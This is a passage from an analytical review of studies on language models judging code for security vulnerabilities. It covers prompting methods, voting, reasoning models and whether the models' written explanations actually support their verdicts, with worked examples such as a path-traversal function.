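The smaller sample also raises doubts about how stable the main results are. With the verdict first in both cases, CodeLlama's F1 with the adaptive prompt was 0.356 on the full set and 0.633 on the subset. DeepSeek-Coder's zero-shot F1 fell from 0.308 to 0.083. These gaps are too large to be explained by chance in sampling, and are as large as most of the differences between prompts.

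### Why the five-vote condition abstained so often

Majority voting had an abstention rate of 55%. Camarato and colleagues attribute this to disagreement between the five answers, but five readable votes between two options can't tie, so the vote can fail only if at least one answer is unreadable.

Unreadable answers don't explain the abstention rate either. Gemma gave a readable verdict on every file when it answered the adaptive prompt once, but the five-vote condition abstained on 39% of the same files. On the smaller sample, the same voting method abstained on only 7.9% of files on average, and on 0.1% for Gemma. The high rate therefore seems more likely to come from a fault in the main run than from a weakness of voting.

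In the smaller sample, F1 with voting stayed within about 0.02 of the single-call figure for every model, whichever line the verdict was on. At temperature 0.2, five calls will usually give the same verdict, and the fixed random seed may have made them even more alike. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether voting over chains of thought would help at a higher temperature.

### Examples that trace the data

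Vulnerability-semantics prompting has better evidence, although the gains vary. Nong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on C and C++ functions in *Assessing and Improving Prompting Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Analysis*. The table shows GPT-4o's results on a part of PrimeVul with 435 vulnerable functions and 15,920 safe ones. The last column is the Matthews correlation between verdicts and labels, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge.

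| Prompt | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.0% | 19.3% | 0.17 |
| Examples with verdicts only | 16.6% | 86.5% | 0.37 |
| Examples with line-by-line reasoning | 7.4% | 17.7% | 0.10 |
| Data-flow instructions, no examples | 31.1% | 16.4% | 0.20 |
| Examples with data-flow reasoning | 39.1% | 32.5% | 0.34 |

Prompts with examples of line-by-line reasoning did worse than prompts without reasoning. The examples describe what each statement does without following the data, and GPT-4o had lower recall and precision with them than with the question alone. In one case from the paper, GPT-3.5 went through a function line by line, found no obvious flaw and classified it as safe. With data-flow examples, it detected that the function copies data into a buffer without checking that the data fits.

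The choice between the two best prompts in the table depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. The prompt with examples that gave only verdicts caught about 72 flaws and raised 11 false alarms. Adding data-flow reasoning caught about 170 flaws and raised about 354 false alarms, or 3.5 extra false alarms for each extra flaw. A developer would usually accept those extra false alarms, even though the correlation is slightly lower.

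Across all the models and datasets, neither the line-by-line examples nor the data-flow instructions without examples differed significantly from the bare question. The data-flow examples were significantly better than every other prompt. The examples that gave only verdicts used the same pieces of code, so this advantage doesn't come simply from showing the judge the relevant types of flaw.

PrimeVul's functions are public, so models may have seen some of them in training. To guard against this, Nong and colleagues collected 103 flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, along with the repaired versions. The best F1 was 47.06% with existing prompts and 48.70% with data-flow examples. They call this improvement modest and conclude that the method may bring no significant benefit on new flaws.

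Their figures for individual models are more encouraging than that comparison. The 47.06% came from Llama 2 13B, which did worse than guessing when it saw only the question, flagging 47% of the flawed functions and 53% of the repaired ones. With data-flow examples, it flagged 39% and 23%, so it could weakly tell the versions apart, although its F1 barely changed. Claude 3 Sonnet also improved. It flagged 39 flawed functions and 38 repaired ones with the question alone, and 33 and 14 with data-flow examples. The examples made both models answer "vulnerable" less often, mainly for repaired functions.

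Other models gained less. For Gemini Pro, giving the model similar functions and their labels as examples worked about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. The results for the three models specialised in code are hard to believe and more plausibly reflect a scoring mistake. CodeLlama's figures imply that it flagged 8% of the flawed functions and 97% of the repaired ones, so reversing its verdicts would be right about 95% of the time.

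*Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2024), an earlier comparison, also found that the best reasoning prompt depended on whether the model had to re-evaluate its answer. An eight-step prompt worked best for GPT-4 Turbo without re-evaluation, but a data-flow prompt did better with it.

### Asking the judge to check its own answer

*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested a prompt called Think & Verify, which includes a re-evaluation step. The judge first analyses the code and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 90%, the judge analyses the code again. It then checks whether each finding is a false alarm before giving a final assessment.

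The test covered ten open-weight models and 593 flaws from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen, with the flawed code paired with its patched version in each case. The comparison prompts were a yes-or-no question, a six-step security checklist and "Think", which asks for structured reasoning without the separate check. The table shows the average scores of the ten models.

| Prompt | Score on flawed code | Score on patched code | Average of the two |
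|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 36.7% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| Six-step checklist | 44.9% | 54.9% | 49.9% |
| Think | 55.5% | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Think & Verify | 57.9% | 57.7% | 57.8% |

The scores appear to give half a point for an unsure answer, since Gemma 2's score on flawed code with the Think prompt (69%) and its share of unsure answers on that code (32%) add up to more than 100%. A judge that guessed would therefore average 50%.

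Think & Verify seems to improve the average by more than 22 points over the yes-or-no question, but the yes-or-no score for patched code is probably wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B flagged almost none of the flawed samples with the yes-or-no prompt. It must have answered "no" nearly every time, so it should have scored close to 100% on patched code. Its published score is 49.92%, and no model scored higher. For nine of the ten models, doubling the published patched-code score gives roughly the result expected from a judge that can't tell flawed code from patched code.

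If every figure in the column is half its correct value, the yes-or-no prompt scores about 68% on patched code and 52% overall. The gain from Think & Verify is then closer to six points than 22. The score on patched code fell by about ten points, so most of the rise on flawed code came from flagging more code. The checklist alone did no better than guessing.

A gain of six points could still be real and useful. Think & Verify also did better on new flaws, averaging 59% against 48% for the yes-or-no question. Zibaeirad takes the results on these new flaws as evidence that the models reason instead of remembering, but ten samples are few for that conclusion. The prompt also combines requests for more text, a confidence score and a second look, so the test doesn't show which of them helped.

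### Other gains and a preference for plain questions

*QuiLL* (2025) reports that structured reasoning prompts increased the number of correct predictions by roughly 6–10% on average, and by considerably more for GPT-4. A prompt that made the model plan before analyzing the code did best overall. A prompt that broke the task into understanding the code, locating a possible flaw and justifying the finding was the most dependable across models. Smaller models sometimes got worse with the other prompts. The count of correct predictions combines verdicts of "flawed" and "not flawed", so it can't show whether the prompts made models better at telling the two kinds of code apart.

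In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) compared zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on 22 models, using a public suite of more than 2,000 Java test cases. They conclude that zero-shot prompts work best for detection. The paper reports scores only for the zero-shot prompt, so it doesn't show how large the difference was or whether it held for every model.

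*Vulnerability Detection* (2025), an overview of the field, cites a study in which even advanced code models reached a balanced accuracy of only about 54.5% when asked directly. Larger models and simple prompt changes did not significantly improve accuracy.

These findings are compatible if what the reasoning contains matters more than whether the model reasons at all. In the studies that report false alarms, generic steps and checklists did little or nothing to help models tell vulnerable code from safe code. The clearest gains came from examples that trace data to a dangerous operation, and the next clearest from prompts that make the model recheck its findings. But the researchers used different models, code and definitions of chain of thought, and nobody has compared all these prompts in one experiment with reliable labels.

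### Models that already reason

One way to build reasoning into a model, described in *VulnLLM-R* (2025), is to fine-tune it on another model's answers with the reasoning written out. Such models often already have the step-by-step instruction in their system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's question), so repeating it in the question may change very little.

The zero-shot results from Johnson and colleagues suggest that built-in reasoning can do what the generic prompt was meant to do.

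| Model | Built-in reasoning | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | No | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o caught nearly every flaw, but mainly because it flagged most of the code. Assuming half the test cases are vulnerable, its false-positive rate was about 69%, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3-mini. The two reasoning models missed slightly more flaws but raised far fewer false alarms, so they were better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. When the researchers renamed variables, methods and classes, F1 fell by 0.05 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for GPT-5, but did not fall for o3-mini.

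However, these models differ in much besides reasoning. To isolate its effect, a researcher would have to test one model with reasoning turned on and off. o3-mini, which has built-in reasoning, also took about twice as long as GPT-4o and cost more.

Zibaeirad's test included two models with built-in reasoning, both versions of DeepSeek-R1. With the six-step checklist, the larger one scored only 25% on flawed code, down from 65% with the yes-or-no question, and became more reluctant to flag anything. With Think & Verify, it averaged 59% over flawed and patched code. Whether that is an improvement depends on the yes-or-no scores, which are doubtful. If the published score for this model is right, its yes-or-no average was 52%, and Think & Verify helped. If that score is half what it should be, the average was 71%, and every reasoning prompt made the model worse. For the smaller version, Think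 & Verify improved the average either way.

A prompt can still give a reasoning model information it would not otherwise have. *Beyond True or False* (2026) compared a basic prompt with one that named the relevant class of flaw, on ten models that included Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Naming the class raised the total number of correct yes-or-no verdicts from 1,172 to 1,222, or about 4%. That is a small gain for a considerable hint, and a reviewer scanning unfamiliar code doesn't know which class to name.

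### Whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier

Written reasoning can make repeated verdicts either more or less consistent. The earlier judge answers "vulnerable" with probability 0.8 at temperature 1 and almost never answers "safe" at 0.2. If it reasons first, its verdict may become less consistent, because it may depend on a sentence about whether the code has cleaned the input. If the judge writes "not cleaned" with a probability of only 0.55 at temperature 1, it will still write "cleaned" in about 27% of calls at 0.2, and then probably answer "safe".

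Reasoning can also make verdicts more consistent. A judge that splits 55 to 45 across repeated calls when it answers immediately may settle on one verdict if its reasoning nearly always finds the line that matters. That verdict may still be wrong, because the reasoning may just as reliably repeat the same false assumption.

Reasoning also makes it harder to measure from a single call how much the verdict varies between calls, because the token probabilities no longer show how close the judge was to the other verdict. After the judge has written several paragraphs concluding that the code is safe, the probability of "safe" will be close to 1, even if another call would have concluded that it is "vulnerable". An evaluator therefore has to repeat the call to measure the variation.

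Security tests provide little direct evidence on whether chain-of-thought answers vary more between runs than short answers do. Camarato and colleagues ran each combination with one fixed seed and left variation between runs to future work. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Software Vulnerability Detection*, voting over several answers to the eight-step prompt at higher temperatures slightly improved results on two of three types of flaw. The answers must have differed at least sometimes, but not necessarily more than short answers would have. Outside security, Atil and colleagues found longer outputs less stable. Kohli found that a step-by-step prompt made different judges' errors more alike on one language task, which would reduce the benefit of voting across a panel.

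### What nobody has tested on current models

The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from August 2025, and its published scores cover only the zero-shot prompt. The detailed comparisons of reasoning prompts mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, many of them small enough to run on one machine. Their results don't show how much a data-flow prompt or a checking step would improve flaw detection by the strongest models of 2026.

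Recent studies often leave out the most useful comparison, which is between a step-by-step prompt and a plain question. *VulInstruct* (2025), for example, uses PrimeVul's step-by-step prompt as its baseline for "direct prompting without enhancements". That baseline is reasonable for testing a new method, but it can't show what the step-by-step prompt itself contributes.

A useful experiment would test one current model on flawed functions and their repaired versions, with labels that experts have checked. It would use two prompts, a plain question and a data-flow prompt with worked examples, each with at least two settings of the model's built-in reasoning. The model would give its verdict last, with a token limit high enough for it to finish reasoning. Ten calls per function would let the researchers measure recall, the false-positive rate and the flip rate for each combination. They should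 also record the tokens used, because the longer prompt is only worth using if it outperforms extra calls with the plain question that use the same number of tokens.

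## Whether the written reasoning supports the verdict

Written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't make a judge more accurate, because it tells a developer what to repair. But that only works if the stated reason is right as well as the verdict. This function returns a report and records who downloaded it:

```python
def get_report(db, user, filename):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO downloads VALUES (?, ?)", (user, filename))
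    with open("/srv/reports/" + filename) as report:
        return report.read()
```

Every user may read the files in the reports folder, but a visitor who requests `../../etc/passwd` gets a system file from outside that folder, so line 3 has a path traversal vulnerability. Suppose a judge calls the function vulnerable and explains that line 2 allows SQL injection by putting user input into a database command. The verdict is right, but the reason is wrong because the question marks keep the input out of the command. A developer who trusted the explanation would rewrite line 2 and leave the vulnerability in line 3.

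Even if the judge correctly names the path traversal on line 3, that reason may not have produced the verdict. The judge might answer "vulnerable" for almost any function that opens a file and then generate an explanation that fits. One test is to repair only line 3 and ask again. If the judge still usually answers "vulnerable", its verdict did not depend on the path traversal. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Faithfulness matters little to a developer who has confirmed the flaw, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict the judge's verdicts on other code.

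### How often a right verdict has a wrong reason

*Beyond True or False* compares the causes ten models named with causes experts had verified, for 114 real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. GPT-5 made the comparisons, and its decisions largely matched those of experts on a sample of 400. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong reasoning. In a separate example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function but blamed a harmless line and described the call that caused the flaw as "good practice".

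The models' accuracy helps explain the 30.3%. They got 52.5% of verdicts right on a set where guessing would get 50%, so many correct verdicts were probably lucky. The total also includes correct "safe" verdicts, which don't require the model to find a flaw, so the share among correct "vulnerable" verdicts may be higher. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the flawed functions but gave the right cause for less than 10%.

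Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, found something similar in newer models. Two security experts read four models' explanations for 64 C functions with a use-after-free flaw and for their repaired versions. GPT-5.5 named the right type of flaw for 16% of the flawed functions, although its accuracy and false-positive rate imply that it flagged about 69% of them as vulnerable. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 13% and about 64%. Each of the four models named the right type in at most about a quarter of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts. Some of the other explanations for those verdicts may have described the right mistake under a related category.

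According to the abstract, about 60% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but that figure isn't in the published results. The closest result is that 61% of Claude Sonnet 5's appeals to outside knowledge, such as earlier vulnerability reports, were wrong.

Human raters gave much higher marks in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations averaged 1.94 out of 2, and only 1.2% scored zero for correctness. Scores like these depend heavily on which explanations the raters see, since a sample of mostly correct detections would score well. The paper also found that models that are better at detecting flaws are also better at explaining them. That can be true even if a correct verdict from any one model doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

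### The mistakes models make

Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Machine*, read 300 responses in which one of 14 models had labelled a function vulnerable. They found no error in 44% of them. The most common mistake was overlooking or misreading a safety check, such as a test that an index is within range or that a pointer leads to usable memory. Of the 159 responses that discussed such checks, 80 got them wrong. Errors about other operations were much less common, appearing in 8% of the responses that discussed arithmetic and 6% of those that discussed pointers.

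Overlooked checks would also explain why judges flag so many repaired functions, because the repair is often just an added check. Steenhoek and colleagues marked the relevant checks in the prompt. This reduced misreadings by 15% to 70% in three models but did not significantly improve their verdicts, perhaps because the models still failed at later steps.

People also make mistakes when they check reasoning. In one example, GPT-4 warned that the size of a memory request could exceed the 32-bit maximum of about 4.3 billion, even though the code limits the inputs. Steenhoek and colleagues count this as an arithmetic error and say the largest possible result is just below that maximum. But the code's limits allow 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, or about 8.6 billion. Their figure is what remains after the number overflows, so GPT-4's arithmetic seems to have been right.

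These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and they judged functions without the surrounding code. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that missing context made models look worse than they were. But later studies find similar mistakes. In *Beyond True or False*, the models often misread the code or ignored evidence against their conclusion, such as an existing check, and less often invented facts. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traces some false alarms to models misreading the order in which complex code runs.

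### Turning an explanation into program states

Hu and colleagues make such mistakes easier to detect by having the model fill in a structured record instead of writing free text. The model lists the relevant variables and operations, then records when each piece of memory is allocated and freed on each path through the code. A use-after-free is any access to freed memory, a double free is an attempt to free it again, and a memory leak is allocated memory that the program can no longer reach. Finally, the model states which of these flaws it found and gives its verdict.

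One example is a C function that removes an entry from a cache. It contains a use-after-free, but a misleading comment suggests that the first step already frees the entry. The table compares the model's explanation with the code.

| Step in the code | Model's explanation | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Call `cache_remove` | Frees the entry | Removes only the key from an index |
| Lower the entry's reference count | Uses freed memory | Uses valid memory |
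| Call `free` | Not mentioned | Frees the entry |
| Write the entry's name to a log | Not mentioned | Uses freed memory |

The verdict is right, but the explanation cites the wrong line. A language model that reviewed the free-text version also relied on the comment. With the structured record, a program can search for the operation that supposedly frees the entry and report that it is missing.

The full audit has eight checks. Ordinary code does most of the checking, and a language model handles questions that need interpretation, such as whether the record relies on an unsupported assumption. Hu and colleagues tested the checks by inserting known errors into records. The check on changes of memory state caught all of them, while the check for missing or invented variables and operations caught 53% to 68%. With GPT-4.1 as the language model, the audit caught only 20% to 47% of the unsupported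 assumptions.

They then audited six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8, on C and C++ functions with five types of memory and resource flaws, each paired with its repaired version. The table shows how often records failed five of the checks.

| What the check requires | Failed, verdict correct | Failed, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The record lists the right variables and operations | 51% | 48% |
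| Every path it uses is one it has declared | 23% | 22% |
| It leaves out no listed operation on a variable it tracks | 31% | 31% |
| Its changes of memory state are correct | 39% | 39% |
| Its verdict agrees with its own steps | 64% | 59% |

A correct verdict is therefore no sign that the record behind it is sound, and a failed check is almost no evidence that the verdict is wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest using the audit to filter out false reports, but on these figures, discarding the records that fail any one of these checks would remove nearly the same proportion of correct verdicts as of incorrect ones. The audit is more useful for showing a reviewer which step of an explanation to examine.

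A failed check also doesn't mean that the model named the wrong flaw, since a record can omit a variable unrelated to the flaw. Some failures may come from the format, because filling in a long form could create contradictions that would not appear in prose. When language models reviewed free-text explanations, they reported contradictions between the steps and the verdict in at most 5% of cases, though the same models caught most of the contradictions that Hu and colleagues had inserted into structured records.

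The paper's claim that language-model judges miss 87% of reasoning errors needs similar caution. The paper counts an error as missed whenever the audit reported one and the language model did not, so the figure assumes that the audit was always right.

### Whether the reason produced the verdict

None of these studies directly tests faithfulness, but some of their results suggest that stated reasons often leave out what influenced the answer. In *Beyond True or False*, researchers made harmless changes to 100 small programs, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They scored the models with a version of F1 that counts a detection only if the model identifies the right cause. With the basic prompt, the average score fell from about 53% to 27%. The flaws had not changed, so superficial features of the code must have affected the answers, though some changes may simply have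 made the code harder to follow.

All six models in the audit by Hu and colleagues flagged the same 103 safe functions, while only 37 flawed functions were missed by all six. The researchers infer that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then invent a reason. That is plausible, but a model that misreads a safety check and bases its verdict on that misreading would produce the same false alarm. Repairing the named flaw and repeating the calls, as in the `get_report` test, would help distinguish these explanations.

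Even when a judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, the stated reason may not be what decided it.

### Prompts that improve the explanation

A prompt can improve explanations much more than verdicts. In *Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Integrity in LLMs via a Structured Prompt Framework*, Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) tested this on network traffic rather than code. The models read 400 records of traffic statistics and decided whether each showed a denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with requests. The structured prompt included instructions to cite the data, avoid unstated assumptions and move from observation to evidence to conclusion.

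Two researchers rated the explanations, apparently on a scale from 0 to 2. The table shows results for four of the models with hand-written prompts, before and after adding the structure. "Faithfulness" here means that the explanation adds no unsupported claims, not that it produced the verdict.

| Model | Accuracy | Use of evidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79.8% → 82.0% | 1.06 → 1.34 | 1.04 → 1.30 |
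| Qwen3 32B | 86.2% → 87.6% | 1.32 → 1.48 | 1.30 → 1.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% → 90.9% | 1.50 → 1.64 | 1.48 → 1.62 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 91.0% → 92.0% | 1.55 → 1.66 | 1.52 → 1.64 |

Across all models, accuracy rose by about 1% to 5%, while the reasoning scores of the smallest models rose by around 40%. The raters agreed closely, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.89, but they had also produced the prompts, so they may have recognised which answers came from the structured version. Another score measured whether the explanation followed the observation–evidence–conclusion pattern, so a high score shows only that the model followed the structured prompt.

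If explanations improve while the accuracy of the verdicts stays nearly the same, the remaining errors could also become harder to notice. Zhou and colleagues did not report separate scores for explanations of wrong verdicts, which would show whether this happened.

### Voting on the named flaw

When making repeated calls, an evaluator can compare the reasons to see whether the votes support each other. Five "vulnerable" votes all support the same finding if they name the same line and cause, but if they name five different flaws, each finding has the support of only one call.

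Suppose a judge reads `get_report` five times, and also reads a repaired version that removes any folder names from `filename`.

| Call | `get_report` | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Path traversal, line 3 | SQL injection, line 2 |
| 2 | Path traversal, line 3 | Safe |
| 3 | SQL injection, line 2 | Path traversal, line 3 |
| 4 | Path traversal, line 3 | Memory exhaustion, line 4 |
| 5 | Safe | Missing permission check, line 3 |
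| "Vulnerable" votes | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Most votes for one flaw | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A majority vote on the verdict flags both versions, but a vote that requires three calls to report the same flaw flags only the original and shows the developer the right line to repair.

This can restore an advantage that self-consistency has on maths problems, where wrong answers tend to differ. The next table assumes independent calls. Each call on the flawed function has a 0.6 probability of naming the real flaw and a 0.2 probability of naming some other flaw. Each call on a safe function has a 0.5 probability of raising a false alarm.

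| Function | Flagged by a 3-of-5 vote on the verdict | Flagged by a 3-of-5 vote on one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 94% | 68% |
| Safe, false alarms spread evenly over five flaws | 50% | 4% |
| Safe, same false alarm every time | 50% | 50% |

The stricter vote removes most false alarms that vary between calls, but it also misses more flawed functions. It does not remove false alarms that recur. Tal and colleagues, for example, saw SQL injection reported in all 25 runs on a function that never contacts a database. The vote can also miss a function with several flaws if the calls name different ones, so a function with many "vulnerable" votes but no agreed flaw should go to a reviewer.

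How well the rule works depends on how consistently the judge names flaws. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) ran several models three times on two sets of code. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B named the same CWE types each time on 82% of items in one set, while DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B did so on 8% of items in the other. Some of the disagreement may be between closely related types, which the evaluator would need to match before counting votes.

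### Keeping the reasoning without relying on it

Keeping the reasoning makes sense even though it is often wrong. A reviewer can check a claim about a specific line much faster than a bare verdict of "vulnerable", and researchers can sort the errors to find out what information would help the model. If it repeatedly misses safety checks, for example, they can supply more of the surrounding code.

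A fluent explanation may persuade a reviewer to believe in a flaw that isn't there or to repair the wrong line. Longer answers also cost more to generate and take longer to read. The stated reason may not have led to the verdict, so correcting it may not change how the model judges other code.

A reviewer can reduce these risks with checks that work even if the explanation is misleading or badly written. The quickest is to look up the cited lines. A program can confirm, for example, that line 3 exists and opens a file. This exposes invented code but not a misreading of real code.

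A more thorough check is to trace the data. In `get_report`, the reviewer would follow `filename` from the visitor to the call that opens the file, looking for any code that cleans or rejects it along the way. The search should include checks that the explanation doesn't mention, since models often overlook them. For the supposed SQL injection, the trace would end at the question-mark placeholders in the query.

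The strongest check is an exploit test, which here could request a harmless file placed outside the reports folder. Wu and colleagues also use such tests to check repairs. Their system applies the repair and runs the attack, which must fail. It then removes the repair and runs the attack again, which must succeed. Without the second run, the attack could appear to fail only because the repair had broken the program. If a developer followed the judge's wrong explanation and rewrote line 2 of `get_report`, the same test would reveal the mistake, because the attack would still work.
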